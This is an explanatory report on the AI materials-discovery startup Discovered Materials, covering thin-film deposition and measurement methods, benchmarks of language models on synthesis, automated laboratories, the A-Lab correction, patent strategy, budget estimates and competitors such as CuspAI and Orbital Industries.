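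In chemical vapour deposition, gases containing the film's elements, called precursors, react on a hot wafer and leave a solid film. Methane and hydrogen, for example, can produce diamond. The gases reach into trenches well, but many of the reactions need temperatures above about 400 °C, the most that finished wiring can survive. Gases that react too early form dust above the wafer, and incomplete reactions leave carbon or hydrogen in the film. Some precursors are toxic or catch fire in air, so a bad recipe can be dangerous.

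Atomic layer deposition splits the chemical reaction into two halves. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes a cycle of four timed steps: a dose of precursor, a purge, a dose of a second gas and another purge. To make aluminium oxide, the precursor is usually trimethylaluminium and the second gas is water vapour. The precursor reacts with the surface until no free sites remain. The water then reacts with the new layer and restores the sites for the next cycle. Too short a dose leaves gaps, and too short a purge lets the two gases mix, which makes the film grow unevenly.

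This method controls thickness very precisely, but it is slow. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nanometres of aluminium oxide, so a film 600 nanometres thick would take 6,000 cycles, or nearly 17 hours at ten seconds per cycle. A candidate with four elements is harder to make, because each element needs a precursor and all the precursors have to work at the same temperature.

### Checking which crystal has formed

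X-ray diffraction measures the spacing between layers of atoms. X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at angles where the waves from successive layers line up:

λ = 2 · d · sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Aluminium nitride has layers 0.249 nanometres apart. With X-rays of 0.154 nanometres, θ is 18 degrees, and a peak appears at 36 degrees because instruments report twice the angle. Researchers compare the full set of peaks with the pattern calculated for the candidate. Small grains widen the peaks, and grains 5 nanometres across would spread the 36-degree peak over about 1.7 degrees. Small grains also scatter phonons, so a broad peak is an early sign of low thermal conductivity.

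The method is less reliable for thin films. A thin film contains so little material that the signal from the wafer below can hide the film's. If all the grains grow in the same direction, only a few peaks appear, and several crystals might fit them. A mixture of two known compounds can also look like one new compound, and an amorphous film produces only a broad hump.

Raman spectroscopy provides a second check. Researchers shine a laser on the film, and a tiny fraction of the light loses energy by making the atoms vibrate. The size of the loss depends on the atoms and their bonds. Diamond's spectrum has a sharp peak at 1,332 inverse centimetres, the unit for these losses, while disordered carbon has broad peaks near 1,350 and 1,580. Raman spectroscopy can therefore find disordered carbon between diamond grains that X-ray diffraction would probably miss. But a silicon wafer under a transparent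 film adds a strong peak, and some vibrations do not show up. A new material has no published spectrum, so researchers have to compare the result with a simulation, which may be wrong.

### Measuring thermal conductivity

A common way to measure the thermal conductivity (k) of a film is time-domain thermoreflectance. Researchers coat the film with a thin layer of metal, often about 80 nanometres of aluminium. One laser pulse warms the metal by a few degrees. A second, weaker pulse measures how much light the metal reflects, which changes by about one part in 10,000 for each degree. Researchers repeat this with longer and longer delays between the pulses to track how fast the metal cools. The metal cools faster if the film conducts heat well.

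The researchers then adjust k in a model of heat flow until the predicted cooling matches the measurement. The model's other inputs are the film's thickness and heat capacity, and the thermal resistance at its boundaries with the metal above and the wafer below. An error in any of these inputs affects the calculated k.

The boundaries matter most in very thin films. Suppose a film has a k of exactly 20, the company's minimum, and each boundary has the typical resistance given earlier for one between two dielectrics. In a film 100 nanometres thick, the boundaries account for 80 percent of the total resistance. If the researchers underestimate the boundaries' resistance by 10 percent, they will calculate a k of 14 and wrongly reject the film. In a film one micrometre thick, the same mistake gives a k of 19.

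Thermal interface materials need a different test. Engineers usually clamp the material between two metal blocks, heat one, cool the other and measure the temperature drop across the joint. The drop depends partly on the resistance where the material touches the metal, so a paste with a high k can perform worse than one with a lower k that fills the gaps better.

### A conductor that suited the factory

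Akash Ramdas, the company's materials scientist, has already worked on a film that formed under conditions a chip factory could use. In *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, Khan, Ramdas and colleagues (2024) studied niobium phosphide as a possible material for the tiny wires on chips. *Science* published the paper in 2025.

Copper is a poor choice for extremely thin wires because electrons scatter from its surfaces. In films thinner than 5 nanometres, its electrical resistivity can be up to ten times higher than in thick ones. Niobium phosphide does the opposite:

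| Film | Thickness | Resistivity (microohm-centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Niobium phosphide | 1.5 nm | 34 |
| Conventional metals | similar | typically about 100 |
| Niobium phosphide, single crystal | bulk | 60 to 70 |

The team attributes this to surface current, which makes up a larger share of the total current as the film gets thinner. Researchers do not yet fully understand why the surface conducts so well.

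For a chipmaker, how the film is made matters as much as its resistivity. The researchers sputtered it at 400 °C, cool enough not to damage wiring already on the chip. Its resistivity was low even though it was an amorphous film with only tiny crystalline regions. Similar materials had usually needed temperatures above 600 °C and a more orderly structure to achieve low resistivity. The team deposited the film at 1.1 nanometres per minute, so the thinnest version took less than 90 seconds.

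The team grew the niobium phosphide on 4 nanometres of niobium and got the figure of 34 by subtracting the niobium's contribution from the measurement. The two layers together had a resistivity of about 51 and, judging by these figures, the niobium carried more than half of the current. A real wire would probably need the niobium layer too, so 51 is the fairer figure for a complete wire.

According to the paper's list of contributions, Ramdas analysed the electrical measurements and helped write the paper. Asir Intisar Khan conceived the idea with Ching-Tzu Chen and carried out the deposition with help from others. Ramdas therefore knows this kind of work well, but the paper is not evidence that he can develop a deposition process himself.

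The approach is hard to repeat with an insulator that carries heat. Niobium phosphide can conduct electricity well in a disordered film, but disorder scatters the phonons that carry heat in an insulator. An insulator grown in the same way might therefore be fully compatible with factory processes and still have a k of only 2 or 3.

### What the company has made

The founders do their own experiments in partner laboratories at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University. They say this let them start quickly, since a university already has the vacuum chambers, gas lines and instruments. But they expect to need an industrial partner eventually because equipment and testing soon become very expensive.

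The founders' main experimental claim concerns the thermal interface materials they say they developed during the Y Combinator programme. Fernholz writes more generally of several materials that match ones major chipmakers already use, and adds that the startup "can't share more details about them". Mohapatra, the Lightspeed partner who led the round, told Fernholz that the founders had already made and tested several new materials. He may have seen results that aren't public, but his firm is also an investor in the company.

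Secrecy is normal before a patent application, but it makes the word "match" vague. The materials could equal a commercial product in thermal conductivity, in total thermal resistance across a joint, or in how long they last under repeated heating. A paste that performs well at first can slowly squeeze out of the joint as the chip warms and cools. Without the name of the product, the test conditions and the number of samples, nobody outside the company can judge the claim.

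Discovered Materials has said less about the one benchmark candidate with a plausible recipe. It calls its work on this material a "best effort attempt". EconoTimes noted that the company had announced no success by 20 October 2026, ten weeks after the benchmark came out, and it has announced none since.

The founders estimated that each attempt would take two weeks, so ten weeks is long enough for five attempts. The delay is only weak evidence that the recipe failed, because the company may instead be waiting for equipment or keeping a promising result secret until it can file a patent.

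### Two weeks against eight hours

One laboratory attempt takes as long as 42 consecutive eight-hour agent runs. GPT-5.6 Sol averages four materials per run, so those runs would produce 168 new candidates. The company could run ten agents at once by paying for more computing, but it would need more people and equipment to make ten materials at once.

Sridhar, the chief executive, acknowledged to Fernholz that much of the work will involve going into laboratories and making things, and that "this is the process that cannot be sped up". But the August press release promised to compress research, including synthesis and laboratory testing, from months into days.

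Sridhar's statement is probably too pessimistic. Discovered Materials says a single experiment takes hours, so most of the two weeks must go to things like preparation, waiting for shared equipment, measurement and repeated trials. Better organisation and robots could shorten those parts, even if the film grows no faster.

The founders say they will need tools for physical and chemical vapour deposition to make the materials, and for X-ray diffraction and Raman spectroscopy to confirm that they have made the right ones. None of these measures thermal conductivity, so they will need another instrument or a partner for that. They are considering developing some of the tools themselves, partly because they sometimes get clever ideas from the models for changing a machine so that it could deposit a new material. They think equipment is as central to the search for new materials as the materials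 themselves, and will probably have to change to keep up with AI.

Custom equipment would let the company avoid waiting for a shared machine and could record every setting automatically. But a film that grows only in a modified chamber would be harder for a chipmaker to adopt than one that grows in a standard tool.

### One recipe, different results

More equipment will not help much if experiments are as hard to reproduce as the founders say. Other laboratories have measured how large the problem can be.

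For *A Machine Learning Approach Capturing Hidden Parameters in Autonomous Thin-Film Deposition* (2024), Zheng, Blake and colleagues grew 24 silver films at the University of Chicago, using the same source temperature and deposition time for each. They measured how much light each film reflected, as a share of all the light it reflected or let through. At one wavelength, this share had a standard deviation of 0.061. The team counted a film as a success if it came within 0.025 of the target. If the results follow a bell curve, even a recipe that hit the target on average would succeed only about a third of the time.

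The unexplained spread came from differences that the researchers could not easily measure, such as the roughness of the glass or traces of gas in the chamber. They began every run with a thin calibration layer instead of tracking down each difference. The layer's reflectivity showed how that sample was growing, and the software adjusted the rest of the run accordingly. Accounting for the calibration layer reduced the unexplained spread to 0.032, which would raise the success rate of a perfect recipe to more than half.

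The rest of the system was automatic. A robot handled up to 72 samples, lasers measured each film inside the chamber, and a statistical model chose the next source temperature. After learning from 17 samples, the system needed an average of 2.3 attempts to reach a requested reflectivity. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* says the team, mostly undergraduates, built the system for less than $100,000. That is about 1 percent of Discovered Materials' seed round.

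The machine removed the work between runs but did not make silver grow faster. The team's formula gives a run length of one to six hours, depending on the temperature of the source. Silver is also an easy case. It has only one element, so it can't form the wrong compound, and the goal was an optical property that lasers can measure in seconds. For a new dielectric, the system would have to identify the crystal and measure its k before choosing the next experiment.

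Other automated laboratories have come closer to those conditions:

- *Machine learning for in-situ composition mapping in a self-driving magnetron sputtering system* (2025) describes a machine that can sputter a new sample every 20 minutes. It learned how power and pressure affect the deposition rate in fewer than ten experiments.
- *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) presents a system that grows gallium oxide films 55 nanometres thick and chooses its own settings. A person still has to carry each sample to the instrument that measures it.
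- *Autonomous Experiments for Thin Films and Bulk Synthesis* combines robotic deposition with X-ray diffraction and Raman spectroscopy, the two checks the founders want. Its demonstration films were titanium dioxide and lithium cobalt oxide, both well-known materials.

These systems show that a laboratory with a working process to adjust can make attempts far more often than once every two weeks. They are weaker evidence that it could work that fast on a material nobody has grown before, because a machine cannot fine-tune a recipe that produces the wrong crystal every time.

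### How much language models know about deposition

The first recipe for a new material has to come from a person or a model. *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues, 2024) describes ALDbench, a test of what models know about atomic layer deposition. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States wrote its 70 questions, which range from how to grow aluminium oxide to which materials the method cannot make. Seven experts graded the answers given by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

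GPT-4o scored 3.7 out of 5 for overall quality. But 36 percent of the questions received at least one below-average grade, and the experts suspected that the model had invented information in at least five answers. It tended to be less accurate on questions that called for more specific answers, which is a serious weakness for recipes because they depend on exact gases, temperatures and times.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later ones have done much better on a related test. Each model had to operate a deposition machine through software. In some tasks the instructions named the gases, while in others they named only the film and the model had to choose the gases itself. Yanguas-Gil gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

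| Model | Gases named | Only the film named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The Argonne models only had to choose from gases already connected to the machine, and a suitable process existed for each film. That may explain why their scores seem to conflict with the company's benchmark, where the grader rejected 91 percent of recipes outright. The Argonne models did worse on processes that appear less often in the literature, and a film that nobody has grown before has no published process at all.

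The models were also inconsistent when they had to improve a process. In a simulated reactor, an agent searched for the shortest doses of gas that would still cover the surface. It nearly always reported success, and the films grew at close to the right rate, but ten runs from the same starting point could end with very different dose times. A person looking at only one run could not see this inconsistency.

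Better data may help more than a better model. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) reports that an agent looking for new sulphides found a good candidate with only a database and simulation models, but also needed a map of known reactions and their procedures to propose a reliable synthesis. Discovered Materials could build a similar collection for thin films, and its own failed experiments would be a valuable part of it.

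Human experts also struggle to make new materials. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) asked chemists and a language model for recipes in one family of crystals, then tested them in a laboratory. For known materials, 83 percent of trials with the chemists' recipes succeeded, compared with 75 percent with the model's. For new materials, the rates were 17 percent for the chemists and 22 percent for the model. When both tried again after seeing the first results, the rates for new materials were 22 percent for the chemists and 14 percent for the model. The samples were small, so the differences between the chemists and the model may be due to chance.

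At a success rate of 20 percent, Discovered Materials would need about five attempts, or ten weeks, for each new material. That estimate may be optimistic, because Bassen and colleagues chose a family likely to contain undiscovered members and counted any sign of a new crystal as a success, even if nobody had intended to make it. In one experiment, barium carbonate reacted with its platinum crucible and produced Ba₃PtO₅, a compound with a new type of structure. In another, the team followed a human's recipe twice and it worked only once. The founders of Discovered Materials describe the same inconsistency.

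### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best-known attempt to automate the making of new materials, and it shows how important it is to identify them correctly. It uses software to choose recipes and robots to mix and heat powders, then examines the products by X-ray diffraction. In 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days.

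That is more than three targets a day, compared with one every two weeks at Discovered Materials. But powders are much easier to automate than films, because a robot can heat many small crucibles without a vacuum chamber or a clean surface.

Chemists soon questioned the result. Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds. In the known versions, different elements shared positions at random, as in MatterGen's oxide of tantalum and chromium, while in the predicted crystals each element had its own positions. The two versions can have almost identical X-ray patterns, especially if the elements scatter X-rays similarly, so software that checks for the ordered crystal may mistake the disordered one for it.

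According to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, the developers replied that "novel" had meant absent from their databases, which were incomplete. In their formal correction of January 2026, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty. They re-examined 40 of the reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. They also stated that the materials were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily to science, and changed the paper's title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

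The correction largely conceded the argument over novelty but defended most of the laboratory work. Making 36 compounds in 17 days is still impressive, even if chemists had made many of them before. The fact that many were already known helps explain why the A-Lab's success rate was so much higher than the 14 to 22 percent that Bassen and colleagues found for unknown materials.

Ben Savitzky, a physicist at the same laboratory, told Dairaghi that "the push to do things faster is what's causing a lot of errors". The A-Lab group has since changed its analysis so that the software passes ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert.

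## How the company plans to earn money, and who it competes with

Discovered Materials plans to earn money from patents and software, not manufacturing. It could license its materials to chipmakers or sell its agent software to companies that want to search for materials themselves. Either way, it will sell to an industry that adopts new materials slowly, and several competitors have far more money.

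### Licences or software

Sridhar told Fernholz that when the company finds a valuable candidate, it will try to patent the material's use in GPUs or the process for making chips with it. It would then license the patent to chipmakers, who would pay a fee or a royalty on each chip they sold. In August 2026 he hoped to have materials worth patenting within a year.

In the online discussion of their benchmark, the founders described another plan to earn money by selling the harness and tools to semiconductor and chemical companies. They were leaning towards starting with the software and expected to pursue both plans in the long run. News reports such as Entrepreneur India's mention only the patents and licences.

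Selling software could bring in money sooner than royalties, which start only when chips containing the material go on sale. Customers with their own laboratories would also pay for the slow experiments. But they would probably want to own whatever they found, and some might compete with the startup for the same patents.

A successful licence could be worth much more. As an illustration, if a chipmaker paid $10 per GPU and sold a million GPUs a year, the startup would receive $10 million annually, more than its seed round. The $10 fee would be a tiny fraction of the price of a data-centre GPU, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

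### What a patent would protect

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention in a particular country, usually until 20 years after the application. The invention must be new and not obvious to a specialist. Nobody can patent a compound that chemists have already described and made, so the company may be unable to patent some of its "new" materials.

The company could still patent a new use for a known compound, or a new way to make it. Suppose chemists have made a compound as a powder for 50 years, and the company discovers that a film of it carries heat out of stacked chips:

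| What the patent covers | What needs a licence | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A stacked chip containing a film of the compound | Selling such a chip, however the maker grew the film | Selling the powder for use in paint |
| Growing the film from two particular gases below 400 °C | Growing it from those gases in that way | Growing the same film by sputtering |

A patent on using the compound in chips is harder for a chipmaker to avoid than one on the process for making the film. It is also easier to enforce, because a specialist can cut open a chip and identify the film, while the process may leave little trace. But a patent office could reject it as obvious if earlier papers showed that the compound conducts heat well. Measurements showing that the film performs unexpectedly well would help answer that objection, so the company needs laboratory results for its patents as well as its customers.

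Publishing the benchmark may have made some patents harder to get. Discovered Materials released more than 500 candidates along with their intended use in 3D chips, and an inventor's own publication can count against a later patent application. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea generally let inventors file within a year of publishing, but Europe allows almost no delay. For anything the company first disclosed on 10 August 2026, the American deadline would fall in August 2027, about when Sridhar hopes to have materials worth patenting.

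The company may have applied for patents before it published, but outsiders can't yet tell because patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months. It could also still patent candidates from its own search that it has kept private, or a working process, since the benchmark's grader rejected nearly all the published recipes.

The company's use of agents could also weaken its patents. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor. If an agent proposed both the crystal and its use, a competitor could challenge the patent by arguing that no person had conceived the invention. Good records of what Ramdas and his colleagues contributed would help the company defend it.

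### The investor's case

Mohapatra, the Lightspeed partner, argues in a statement quoted by Pulse 2.0 that the slow arrival of new materials increasingly limits progress in chips. He told Fernholz that the search for them is "a bit of playing whack-a-mole with atomic structures", because a material is useful only if it has all the necessary properties at once.

Mohapatra expects that as AI models improve, many suppliers will offer much the same service for predicting new substances. He expects the scarce skill will then be choosing the right candidates and making them. He thinks Discovered Materials has an advantage because Ramdas knows the field well and the founders can run a laboratory that tests candidates quickly.

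The company's benchmark supports the first part of this argument. Seven models from three suppliers all found candidates that passed the simulations, but only one candidate came with a plausible recipe. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) also argues that scarce data and complex synthesis make materials science different from image or language generation. Smit and Garcia think AI can produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

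If laboratory work is the bottleneck, a rich competitor has an advantage over a small company because it can buy more deposition machines and hire more people to run them. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* gives one reason to think that rich competitors may not do so. It argues that companies such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences advertise few jobs for experimentalists compared with machine-learning engineers, which suggests that they do not see experimental data as the bottleneck. However, job advertisements are a crude measure, and a company with $300 million can change its hiring plans quickly.

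CuspAI, a British competitor, could match Discovered Materials' entire seed round by spending 2 percent of its latest funding on heat in chips. Discovered Materials, as a specialist, therefore has its best chance if larger companies spread their money across many problems. Ramdas's experience is harder to match than the startup's funding, but a larger company could hire several people with similar backgrounds.

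Mohapatra's argument is also a problem for the plan to sell software. If prediction becomes a commodity, customers will not pay much for a harness that mainly predicts. They might pay for good filtering, including the experts' rubrics, the checks against cheating and the records of failed experiments. Sridhar told Fernholz that the company's unique data and expertise would help it compete with the leading AI labs. But at two weeks per attempt, its experimental data will grow slowly, and a large chemical company may already have decades of unpublished results.

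### From a good film to a chip factory

The company calls the gap between the laboratory and the factory the "valley of death". Much of the hundreds of millions of dollars that it says the crossing costs goes on work that follows a good sample:

- Engineers have to grow the film evenly on whole wafers. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has about 177 times the area of a sample 2 centimetres square.
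- Suppliers have to provide the ingredients in large quantities and at very high purity. The new elements must not contaminate machines that the factory uses for other products.
- The chipmaker builds test chips, heats and cools them repeatedly, and applies high voltages for long periods to find out when the insulator fails.
- A trial production line shows how many chips the new step ruins. The chipmaker's own customers then have to approve the result.

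Even a company with its own laboratories and factories needs years to get a new material into its products. Intel announced in November 2003 that it had found a new insulator for its transistors, and began selling processors with the hafnium-based material in November 2007.

Chipmakers have good reason to be careful about new materials. If a factory makes $10 billion worth of chips a year and a new film ruins 1 percent of them, the factory loses $100 million a year, or 11 times the startup's seed round. The film would have to improve the remaining chips enough to make up for that loss.

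In the online discussion, the founders agreed that the industry avoids risk and said they had seen promising startups get stuck for years because of it. One commenter suggested starting with sensors, microscopic mechanical devices or high-power electronics, whose makers are more open to new materials. The founders said they would explore this. Use in these markets could provide evidence that a film is reliable, but it would still have to pass a GPU maker's tests.

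Another commenter expected the largest chip companies to be doing their own searches already, and had heard that IBM used machine learning to improve its chips before language models became common. The IBM claim is second-hand, but there is better evidence that large companies are interested. TSMC researchers helped write the review of thermal materials by Woon and colleagues, and Fernholz mentions that Panasonic has developed new semiconductor materials with Citrine Informatics, an AI company. Such companies could be good customers for the agent software, or they could decide they don't need it.

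### Would chipmakers pay?

A new material might also be too expensive. One commenter cited the example of replacing silicon dioxide with ruthenium oxide, which contains a rare metal. The founders replied that they chose semiconductors partly because the industry cares less about price than other industries do and will pay for performance. They admitted that the effort of adopting a new material is a separate problem.

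They are probably right about the price. A film of ruthenium oxide one micrometre thick would weigh about half a gram on a 300-millimetre wafer. At $50 a gram it would cost $25, or $250 if the deposition process wasted 90 percent of the material. A finished wafer of advanced chips costs more than $10,000 and holds dozens of large GPUs.

Better cooling would also be worth paying for. In the earlier example, a better thermal interface material made the chip 10.5 °C cooler, when the total allowed temperature rise was 50 °C. A data centre could then run warmer coolant, and might need less refrigeration and water. Alternatively, the chip could use about 27 percent more power without getting hotter than before, because the temperature rise is proportional to power.

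Chipmakers are willing to pay for performance, but even if the film were free, they would have to spend years testing it and risk ruining chips. An interface material would be easier to sell because engineers can test it on finished processors. If the company has matched commercial products, as it claims, such a material may be its quickest route to a sale.

### What $9 million can cover

The company has not published a budget, but rough assumptions show how far the money might go over two years:

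| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 people at $250,000 a year each | $4.0 million |
| Laboratory equipment | Small machines for research | $2.5 million |
| Agent runs | 1,000 runs at $500 | $0.5 million |
| Laboratory experiments | 1,000 experiments at $500 | $0.5 million |
| Prizes for open problems | All five awarded | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $8.5 million |

The $500 for an agent run assumes 100 million tokens at $5 per million. An agent run and a laboratory experiment would then cost about the same, so most of the extra expense of laboratory work would come from people and equipment. The prizes may cost nothing, because the company pays only if somebody solves the problems.

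The remaining $500,000 could pay for rent and a few patent applications, but not for a factory-sized deposition machine, which can cost several million dollars. Once the company had well-tested samples, a chipmaker or an equipment supplier would have to pay for most of the later work, and would probably demand a large share of the profits.

### The competitors

The main competitors differ in how they find materials and in how close they are to selling something:

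| Company | Recent funding | Method | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered Materials | $9 million, August 2026 | Agents on rented language models, its own physics models, university laboratories | Trying to make one benchmark candidate |
| CuspAI | $450 million, July 2026 | Agents that search a database, generate candidates and simulate them | Working with more than 45 companies and laboratories |
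| Periodic Labs | $300 million, 2025 | Agents connected to physical laboratories | Plans custom materials for chip, space and defence companies |
| Orbital Industries | $50 million, May 2026 | Its own atomic simulation model, followed by development and sale of products | Chip companies are testing its cooling fluid, due in 2027 |

CuspAI is the most direct competitor. Fortune's *CuspAI raises 100 million in new venture capital funding AI for chemistry* (2025) put its value at $520 million in September 2025, based on one source familiar with the deal. Ten months later, investors valued it at $2.6 billion, as Dina reported in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (2026). A customer describes the properties it needs, and CuspAI's agents look for existing materials or design new ones. They also simulate whether anyone could make them, according to Kleiner Perkins' *CuspAI a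 search engine for materials that don't exist yet*. Kleiner Perkins co-led CuspAI's $450 million funding round, so it has an interest in praising the technology.

CuspAI's partners may matter more than its money. They include Nvidia and Samsung, as well as Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, which make much of the world's equipment for depositing films on wafers. The partners plan to pool data, laboratories and computing power. If CuspAI finds a promising insulator, it could ask these companies to test the material on the kind of machine chip factories use, while Discovered Materials would first have to find a partner. But the partners are not obliged to adopt any material, and those that compete with one another may be reluctant to share their best data.

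Like Mohapatra, Periodic Labs considers experiments important, and its agents learn from results in physical laboratories, according to TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025). One of its main goals is a superconductor that works at up to 200 kelvin (−73 °C) at ordinary pressure, compared with a record of about 135 kelvin. That goal may take money and attention away from chip cooling, but the equipment and experimental data could be useful for both.

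Orbital Industries has gone furthest towards selling a product. It used its simulation model, Orb, to screen hundreds of thousands of candidates for a cooling fluid without PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals that governments increasingly restrict. Kahn (2026) reports in *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* that the company has made a family of suitable molecules and found a manufacturer to produce them in quantity. Jonathan Godwin, Orbital's chief executive, says such a fluid would traditionally take ten years and $100 million to develop, and that Orbital did it in months for far less.

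Orbital plans to sell its materials directly, along with the cooling systems that use them. It can keep more of the profit than a company that licenses patents, but it also has to pay for manufacturing and support. Its product complements a better film inside the chip, since heat has to cross both the chip and the coolant. The two companies compete more for investors who want to fund a solution to the heat problem than for sales.

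Fernholz also names SandboxAQ, which Alphabet spun out in 2022, and MatNex, which has used AI to look for permanent magnets without rare-earth elements. He says Discovered Materials is betting that its narrow focus on heat in chips will help it compete with these broader efforts.

Investors are putting even larger sums into general AI for science. Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026, and on 2 December Dean announced its $1.2 billion seed round in *Our Seed Round* (2026). That is 133 times what Discovered Materials raised, and about $28 million for each of Discovery Loop's 43 team members. Lightspeed also invested in this round.

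Discovery Loop wants to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering in general, and has not announced a materials laboratory. Better general models would help Discovered Materials, but also its customers and competitors, as one would expect from Mohapatra's argument about commodities.

The $9 million round is ordinary by the standards of Indian deep-tech startups, which had raised $1.62 billion in 140 rounds by July 2026, according to Entrepreneur India, an average of about $11.6 million per round. The startup's problem is that its competitors have raised much more.

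### The commercial record

In August 2026 Fernholz reported that nobody had yet deployed an AI-discovered material commercially at scale. He cited MatNex's magnets and the semiconductor materials from Panasonic and Citrine as promising candidates that had not reached that point. No company seems to have announced such a deployment by early December.

Predicting large numbers of materials has not been enough. Google DeepMind's GNoME project announced hundreds of thousands of new predicted crystals in 2023, but *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* says its writer knows of no new material that came out of it. This is one person's impression, and it is hard to prove that nobody has used the predictions.

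The lack of products is weak evidence against today's methods, because if a material takes five to ten years to reach a factory, even an excellent candidate from 2023 might not be on sale yet. The lack of products is a much stronger reason not to expect royalties soon, since nobody has shown that AI can shorten the years of testing that follow a discovery.

Orbital's cooling fluid may be the first real test. Godwin expects it to go on sale alongside the next generation of GPUs in 2027, and says it would be the first AI-designed molecule to reach the market in any industry. A fluid is easier to bring to market than a film, because a data centre can drain and replace one that fails, while a bad film inside a chip ruins the chip.
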